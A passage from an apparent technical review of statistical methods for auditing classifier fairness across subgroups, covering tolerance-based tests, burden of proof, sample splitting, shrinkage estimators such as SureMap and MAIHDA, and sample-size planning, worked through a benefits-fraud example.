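Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, combine this with Benjamini-Hochberg to flag subgroups. In simulations, their intervals came closer to the stated coverage than bootstrap intervals did and took a tiny fraction of the time to compute. The speedup matters less because Cherian and Candès already needed under a second for each COMPAS audit. On the COMPAS data, Tang, Xie and colleagues found that Black men under 25 got high-risk predictions unusually often and white women got them unusually rarely. These are differences in the rate of high-risk predictions, so they partly reflect base rates and can't be compared directly with the false positive findings above.

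Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, put the tolerance at the center. Any gap from zero up to the tolerance counts as acceptable, and the test asks whether the data are compatible with any value in that range. They set the cut-off for the hardest acceptable case, a gap exactly at the tolerance. In large samples the false alarm rate is then 5% at that point and close to zero for smaller gaps. The method also gives a lower bound on the gap, which the auditor can read in three ways:

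- If the bound is above the tolerance, the auditor can certify a violation.
- If it is above zero but within the tolerance, there is a gap, but it may be an acceptable one.
- If it is zero, the data don't establish a gap in that direction.

The lower bound on B-younger's FPR gap is about 18 points, which clearly violates the five-point tolerance set at the start of the fraud example. The lower bound on B-older's FNR gap is just over three points. That gap was significant under the earlier Benjamini-Hochberg test, but the data don't show that it exceeds the tolerance.

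These bounds treat A's rates as known. Tang and colleagues assume that the error in the reference rate is negligible. A's FNR doesn't strictly meet this assumption, because it comes from 400 frauds in the same test set. Allowing for that error would lower B-older's bound by a little under a point. B-younger's bound would barely change, because A's FPR comes from 1,600 honest claimants.

A test this strict misses many real violations. If B-older's true FNR gap were ten points, twice the tolerance, an audit with 120 frauds would certify a violation only about three times in ten. The paper therefore adds two screening tests for early warning, which detect more gaps just above the tolerance but also raise more false alarms near it. An agency could run the screening tests every month and use the strict test only when deciding whether to withdraw the classifier.

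### What a clean result could have missed

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, test an audit procedure for clinical risk models by trying to make it fail. They point out that a clean result has at least three possible explanations: there is no disparity, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small. The printed report looks the same in each case.

Roy and colleagues generated artificial patients for 16 diseases, so that they would know the right answer in advance, and compared groups by 15 attributes, such as insurance, income and housing. They used a conditional permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the group labels among patients with the same true outcome and recalculates the gap each time. In the fraud example, this would mean repeatedly assigning the label "B-younger" at random to 40 of the honest claimants in A and B-younger and counting how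 often at least 16 of those 40 were flagged, which gives the one-in-a-million figure again. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all the combinations of disease and attribute.

They found that the size of a gap only roughly predicted whether the test would detect it. The rank correlation between an attribute's gap and the number of diseases in which it reached significance was 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that the test could reliably detect with the available data. The two attributes that never reached significance had the two smallest adjusted gaps.

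Two comparisons in the fraud example show why the report should include the minimum detectable effect. B-older's FPR and B-younger's FNR both match A's exactly. Without any correction, a true gap would have to be about six points in B-older's FPR, or about 28 points in B-younger's FNR, to have an 80% chance of being detected. The zero gap in B-older's FPR is therefore fairly reassuring, but the zero gap in B-younger's FNR would be unsurprising even if the classifier missed a third of that subgroup's fraudsters.

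The second explanation for a clean result was harder to detect. One part of the audit checks whether a disparity comes from proxies, which are features that stand in for group membership. It was right in all 144 controlled cases, but when Roy and colleagues gave it the wrong list of proxies, it recognized none of 48 cases and gave no warning. A larger sample wouldn't have helped. These results all come from artificial data, so they show how the audit behaves but nothing about real patients.

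### Who has to prove what

Tang, Xie and colleagues' method gives a "certificate of fairness" to a classifier whose interval includes zero. B-younger's FNR would get one based on 20 frauds, and would be even more likely to get one with five. Failing to find a gap can't count as evidence of fairness when having less data makes that failure more likely.

Himmelreich and colleagues describe the choice as one about the burden of proof. Their "optimist" presumes that a classifier is fair until the data show otherwise, and their "pessimist" presumes the reverse. Both apply a minimum standard of performance, *c*, to every group, rather than asking for equal performance. With *m* as a group's measured performance and SE as its standard error:

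- The optimist declares the classifier unfair if *m* + 1.64 × SE is below *c* for any group.
- The pessimist declares it fair only if *m* − 1.64 × SE is above *c* for every group.

Suppose the classifier must catch at least 70% of frauds in each group. It catches 80% in A, 70% in B-older and 80% in B-younger. The optimist passes the classifier because no group is clearly below 70%. The pessimist fails it because the true rate could be as low as 63% in B-older and 65% in B-younger. The auditor can also report the highest standard the classifier passes, instead of choosing one in advance. That standard is 77% for the optimist and 63% for the pessimist.

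The same reasoning applies to gaps. With a tolerance of five points, the optimist asks whether the data show a gap above five, and the pessimist asks whether they show one below five. The upper bounds here are one-sided 95% bounds on the excess over A, without correction:

| | Measured gap | Upper bound | Shown to exceed 5 points? | Shown to be under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, B-older | 0 | 3 | No | Yes |
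| FPR, B-younger | 30 | 43 | Yes | No |
| FNR, B-older | 10 | 18 | No | No |
| FNR, B-younger | 0 | 15 | No | No |

Two of the four comparisons are settled, one as fair and one as unfair. The other two would pass the optimist's test but fail the pessimist's, so an auditor's verdict on either would depend on which test the auditor chose.

Himmelreich and colleagues leave multiple testing aside, but only the optimist's test needs a correction for it, because each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm. The pessimist's test wrongly passes an unfair classifier only if a group that truly falls short passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many groups there are. However, the pessimist's test requires every group to pass, so one small group can block the whole classifier.

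The two tests create different incentives for collecting data. If the auditor found 80 frauds in B-younger instead of 20, and the classifier still caught 80% of them, the lower limit would rise from 65% to 73%, which helps under the pessimist's test. The upper limit would fall from 95% to 87%, so the extra data could only hurt under the optimist's test. Himmelreich and colleagues report that their measures encourage data collection, because more data can also improve the classifier. If the classifier is already fixed, more data helps only under the pessimist's test.

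That is a good reason to put the burden on whoever runs the classifier. A benefits agency can investigate more claims and record more ages, which its claimants can't do. But a strict burden would be impossible to meet for some groups. Showing that B-younger's FNR gap is under five points would take about 305 frauds from that subgroup instead of 20, even if the measured gap stayed at zero. An agency that has collected all the data it reasonably can should be able to report such a gap as unresolved.

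### Confirming a finding on separate data

Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections both require the full list of comparisons. After a search through thousands of attribute combinations, that list includes every subgroup the search could have returned, and correcting for all of them leaves little statistical power. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the test set when there are too many possible subgroups to test directly. The auditor uses one part to find a short list of subgroups, for example with a decision tree, and tests only those on the other part.

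As in any planned breakdown, the auditor must decide what to test, including the exact age limits, before looking at the second part of the data. Because the second part wasn't used to choose the subgroups, the correction for multiple tests only has to cover the short list. For the same reason, the gap measured there isn't exaggerated by picking the worst of many subgroups.

Splitting the test set reduces statistical power. Suppose the auditor splits the fraud test set in half and the error rates are the same in both halves. In the second half, the classifier wrongly flags 8 of B-younger's 20 honest claimants and 80 of A's 800. The p-value is 0.0006, so that finding holds up. The classifier also misses 18 of 60 frauds in B-older, compared with 40 of 200 in A. With half the data, the p-value for that difference rises from 0.02 to 0.10.

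Whether to split depends on how many subgroups the auditor searched. If the true FNRs are 30% in B-older and 20% in A, the chance of detecting the gap is roughly:

| Method | Power |
|---|---|
| One planned test on all the data | 63% |
| Holm on all the data, four comparisons, after B-younger's FPR has passed | 47% |
| One test on the second half | 38% |
| Bonferroni on all the data, 1,000 subgroups (each p-value must be below 0.05/1,000) | 5% |

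Splitting the data is wasteful for four planned comparisons but far better for a search through 1,000 subgroups, provided that the auditor finds B-older in the first half. No method would work well in the quarter-sized test set. A split would leave five honest younger claimants in the second half, and two wrong flags among them would give a p-value of 0.09.

An auditor can use the second part only once. If a developer adjusts the classifier after seeing the results and tests it again on the same claims, the test is no longer independent. A random split also protects only against chance, because both halves come from the same period and share the same labeling errors. Roy and colleagues found a related problem when they monitored artificial patients for changes in fairness over time. False alarms depended much more on which set of patients they had generated than on the disease, so an alarm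 threshold tuned on one set didn't carry over to another. Claims from a later month are a harder test than a held-out half. Amsterdam's gaps changed direction only when the city tried its model on live applications. The change came from new applicants, so no split of the historical data could have revealed it.

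## Estimating error rates for subgroups with little data

In the quarter-sized test set, the classifier wrongly flagged 4 of B-younger's 10 honest claimants. That result was not statistically significant after Holm's correction, but the auditor may still need an estimate of B-younger's FPR. The raw rate of 40% is calculated from those ten people alone, without data from the other 480 honest claimants in the test set.

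Shrinkage uses them by pulling a small subgroup's estimate toward what is known of similar or larger groups. The simplest way is to add imaginary people. Suppose the auditor's prior information (what they would have assumed before seeing B-younger's results) is worth 20 people at A's FPR of 10%. They add 20 honest claimants, two of them wrongly flagged:

(4 + 2) / (10 + 20) = 20%

The result is a weighted average of 40% and 10%. B-younger's own rate has a weight of n/(n + 20), where n is its number of honest claimants, so the weight is one-third when n is 10 and two-thirds when n is 40. *MESD* (2026) uses the same formula to steady a different measure, the stability of a model's explanations in small intersectional subgroups.

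Here, shrinkage halves the estimated rate and cuts the gap from A from 30 points to 10. The raw rate was probably closer to the truth, since the rate is still 40% in the full-size test, which has four times as much data. The 95% interval for the shrunken estimate runs from 8% to 36%. It excludes 40% because, under the prior, B-younger had only about a 1 in 1,200 chance of having a true FPR of 40% or more.

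### Less noise, more bias

Shrinkage makes an estimate less noisy but biases it toward the prior. With ten honest claimants and the same prior, the typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points) are:

| True FPR | Error of the raw rate | Error of the shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| 40% | 15.5 | 20.7 |

The shrunken rate does better if the true FPR is between 3% and 31%. It also counters the exaggeration that comes from picking the worst subgroup. In the earlier example of 20 identically treated subgroups, this prior would lower the highest rate from 24% to 17% on average.

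The auditor can use a method called empirical Bayes to set the strength of the prior from the data. It estimates how much true rates vary between subgroups, after a correction for noise like Cochran's, and shrinks the subgroup estimates more if that variation looks small. For A, B-older and B-younger in the quarter-sized test, the version in Herlihy and colleagues gives a prior centered on 14.8% with the weight of 20 people, and an estimate of 23% for B-younger. This calculation is rough because it uses only three subgroups.

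### Structured regression

Pulling every subgroup toward one number wastes information. An estimate for older Hispanic women could also draw on other older patients, other Hispanic patients and other women. Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression does this in five steps, which they demonstrate on their diabetes records:

1. Compute the raw rate in each subgroup, and treat it as the true rate plus noise. Each measure, such as the FPR or the FNR, gets its own model.
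2. Estimate the noise. Variance estimates from tiny subgroups are unreliable, so the method assumes that the variance is σ²/n in every subgroup and estimates one shared σ² from all of them.
3. Describe each subgroup with yes-or-no features. Four racial or ethnic categories, four age ranges and two genders give 10 features for single attribute values and 32 for complete combinations. The analyst can add explanatory features, such as the average number of earlier hospital visits.
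4. Find the coefficients that minimize the sum below.
5. Choose the penalty λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to nine-tenths of the data and checks it on the rest.

The quantity in step 4 is

sum over subgroups of (predicted rate − raw rate)² / variance + λ × sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes

The model reproduces the raw rates when λ is zero and predicts the same rate for everyone when λ is very large. For values in between, all eight subgroups of patients aged 80 and over share one coefficient for that age range, so each subgroup's estimate also uses data from the other seven.

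This kind of penalty, known as the lasso, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. A combination such as "Hispanic women aged 80 and over" keeps its own coefficient only if its raw rate differs enough from the prediction to outweigh the penalty. The raw rate of a small subgroup has a large variance, so the difference has to be bigger. Herlihy and colleagues found the individual coefficients too unstable to interpret, so they instead test whether adding interactions to an ordinary regression significantly improves its fit.

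Ordinary confidence intervals around lasso estimates are too narrow because the estimates are biased. Herlihy and colleagues therefore fit a second regression that penalizes only the features the lasso dropped, then repeat both steps on data rebuilt from reshuffled prediction errors. The resulting intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and were up to 20% narrower than intervals computed separately for each subgroup. Narrowing the separate intervals by 20% would require about 56% more data.

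They checked accuracy by drawing 20 samples of 5,000 from 73,988 hospital admissions and treated the results on the full set as the truth. For subgroups with 25 patients or fewer, structured regression was far more accurate than separate estimates. But empirical Bayes and the James-Stein estimator, a shrinkage formula from 1961, did about as well, so most of the gain seems to come from using any shrinkage at all. Structured regression tended to be best in small subgroups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better in large ones. The choice of model still matters, because an earlier Bayesian method, model-based metrics, gave the narrowest intervals, but they too often didn't contain the true value.

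### Bayesian models of intersectional fairness

*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) compares several ways of estimating how often a classifier gives each subgroup a particular outcome. The simplest adds the same small number to the count of each outcome. Ferrara and colleagues add one in their test for small subgroups, which changes 4 of 10 (40%) to 5 of 12 (42%). This avoids rates of exactly zero but pulls every estimate toward 50%, which makes little sense for an FPR.

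Their preferred model, hierarchical logistic regression, first predicts each subgroup's rate by adding up the effects of its attributes on the log-odds scale. It then allows for departures from these predictions, assuming that they follow a bell curve, and estimates their typical size from all the subgroups together. It produces a range of plausible rates for every subgroup, from which the auditor can compute a range for any summary figure.

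Foulds and colleagues didn't test the model on FPRs or FNRs. One of the measures they used, differential fairness, is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between two subgroups' chances of the same outcome. A chance four times as high in one subgroup as in another gives at least 1.39. They estimated this measure from 1% of each data set and compared the result with a consensus of all their models on the full data:

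| Method | Average error, census data | Average error, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Small number added to each count | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian logistic regression, attribute effects only | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian naive Bayes | 1.61 | 2.08 |

The hierarchical model was more accurate than the raw rates on both data sets, but on COMPAS the simpler model without subgroup departures was more accurate still. Borrowing information from other subgroups through a bad model can give worse estimates than the raw rates. On COMPAS, naive Bayes, which assumes that attributes are independent within each outcome, was almost four times as far off as the raw rates.

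### SureMap

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) is closely related to structured regression, and the two papers share two authors. It assumes that each subgroup's true rate is the sum of an effect shared by everyone, an effect for each attribute, an effect for each combination of attributes, and an effect of its own. It also assumes that each kind of effect follows a bell curve around zero. SureMap estimates the width of each curve with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that predicts an estimator's error from the same data, so it doesn't need to set data aside for tuning. It usually keeps all the effects and shrinks them, whereas the lasso drops some entirely.

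Like structured regression, SureMap assumes a variance of σ²/n with one σ² for all subgroups. The shared σ² fits the fraud example badly, because σ² is 0.09 at an FPR of 10% and 0.24 at 40%.

In tests on the diabetes and census data, SureMap was significantly more accurate than raw rates, a single pooled rate, a James-Stein estimator and structured regression, with the largest gains in small subgroups. On speech recognition data, it was about as accurate as James-Stein. The diabetes and census tests used overall error, not the FPR or FNR. Khodak and colleagues also left out subgroups with fewer than 40 cases in the full data because they couldn't establish their true error rates.

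SureMap can also borrow information between organizations that use the same classifier. The organizations need to share only each subgroup's rate and size, plus an estimate of σ². Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californian records and evaluated it in the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. With a tenth of the data, estimates that borrowed between places typically had half the error of the raw rates, and they were more accurate in all but two places. Unlike the pooled audits that New York allows, SureMap lets each organization's rates differ.

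### Harms that exist only at an intersection

Suppose again that the auditor obtained ages for A and found 160 honest younger claimants there with an FPR of 10%. The rate is then 10% in every subgroup except B-younger. A main-effects model, which has one effect for group and one for age and adds them up, can't represent this pattern. Its best fit, with each subgroup weighted by size, is:

| Subgroup | Measured FPR | Main-effects estimate |
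|---|---|---|
| A-older | 10% | 9.4% |
| A-younger | 10% | 15.3% |
| B-older | 10% | 12.7% |
| B-younger | 40% | 18.6% |

The model more than halves B-younger's rate and attributes part of the excess to age and part to group, so A-younger and B-older appear to be treated worse than they are. In the quarter-sized test, a true FPR of 18.6% would produce four or more wrong flags among ten people about one time in ten, so B-younger's excess looks like noise. In the full test, the same rate would produce 16 or more among 40 people only about one time in 750.

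The models above allow subgroups to depart from their main effects, but with little data they mostly suppress those departures. Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022), in *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, simulated 192 intersections and tested a multilevel model that epidemiologists call MAIHDA. Its structure is nearly the same as that of Foulds and colleagues' hierarchical regression. With 2,000 people and an outcome affecting about 15% of them, the random error in a typical intersection was 13 percentage points for raw rates and 2.4 for MAIHDA. But MAIHDA's estimates were biased by as much as 12 points, compared with 2.5 for raw rates. With 5,000 people, MAIHDA's worst bias was still nearly 12 points. Overall, MAIHDA was the most accurate intersectional method in small samples, but it was no more accurate in them than a plain main-effects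 model.

A method's average accuracy won't reveal this problem if most subgroups follow the additive pattern. In Khodak and colleagues' tests, most of SureMap's advantage came from shared and single-attribute effects, and adding effects for pairs of attributes made the method slightly worse. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) notes that shrinkage lowers the average error across many estimates but can invalidate the interval for any one of them. The problem arises partly because standard models learn a single amount of variation and apply it to every subgroup. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) identifies this restriction in surveys that estimate results for small areas.

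An auditor can check for such a harm by listing each subgroup's raw error rate beside its main-effects estimate, with an interval for the difference. Summary statistics can miss a harm confined to one subgroup. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* gives the example of 384 subgroups where all but one follow the additive pattern and the exception barely affects the summary. It also warns that shrinkage can hide a true interaction if the subgroups are too small.

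A formal test for interactions helps, but it can detect a false interaction or miss a real one. When Herlihy and colleagues constructed data with an effect only among white middle-aged patients, their test detected it (p = 0.002). But it also detected a strong interaction between age and race in another constructed data set, where results depended only on patients' number of diagnoses. In recordings used to test speech recognition, an interaction between race and gender was significant when they treated 4,282 audio snippets as independent, but not when they averaged the snippets for each of the 105 speakers.

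The auditor can also simulate data in which one subgroup is harmed and check how much of that harm shows up in a method's estimates. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulates clinical trials in which a treatment works overall but fails in one subgroup, and reports the error, bias and interval coverage for that subgroup separately. A fraud auditor could raise one small subgroup's FPR to 40% in simulated data and see how close the method's estimate comes to 40%.

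### Reporting raw and shrunken rates together

Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased toward less disparity and could make a classifier look fairer than it is. The raw rate exaggerates the differences between small subgroups, so readers need both:

| B-younger's FPR | Quarter-sized test | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 4 of 10 | 16 of 40 |
| Raw rate (95% interval) | 40% (17–69%) | 40% (26–55%) |
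| Shrunken rate (95% interval) | 20% (8–36%) | 30% (19–42%) |

When the two rates differ this much, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, so the auditor should also report the estimates from other priors. In the quarter-sized test, a prior worth 5 people at 10% gives an estimate of 30%, and one worth 50 people gives 15%. Centering the prior on A's rate also presumes equal treatment, which puts the burden of proof on B's younger claimants. The auditor should therefore choose and publish the prior before seeing the results.

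### How many more cases to check

More data reduces noise without adding bias. For an interval of plus or minus 5 points, 1.96 standard errors must equal 0.05, so the number of honest claimants needed is

n = FPR × (1 − FPR) × (1.96 / 0.05)²

If the true FPR is 10%, the auditor needs about 140 honest claimants from B-younger. Only 40 of the 2,500 claims in the full test set (1.6%) are honest claims from this group, so a random sample would need about 8,750 claims to include 140 of them. If the true FPR is 40%, the auditor needs 369 honest claimants and a sample of about 23,000 claims. If the true FNR is 20%, the auditor needs 246 fraudulent claims from the group and a sample of nearly 31,000.

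Sampling from the subgroup directly requires far fewer checks. Two-thirds of B-younger's claims are honest, so checking 210 randomly chosen claims from this subgroup would yield about 140 honest ones. The auditor would then have to give B-younger's claims less weight when computing rates for B as a whole.

The formula is an approximation for large samples. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which audits disagreement between clinical models, found that intervals of this type contain the true value less often than they should. An auditor should therefore plan for somewhat more cases than the formula gives.

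Some subgroups are so rare that a random sample would have to be impractically large to include enough of their members. In one of Herlihy and colleagues' samples of 5,000 patients, six were Hispanic women over 80. Even if all six were truly negative cases, a random sample would need about 117,000 patients to include 140 such cases. That is more than the roughly 99,000 usable admissions that 130 US hospitals recorded in ten years.

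Cases without true labels are easier to get, since an agency has a flag and some personal details for every claim, including those nobody investigated. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) develops a way to combine these cases with a smaller labeled set. It warns that an earlier method of this kind can give very precise but biased estimates for subgroups when its assumptions about the form of the data are wrong.
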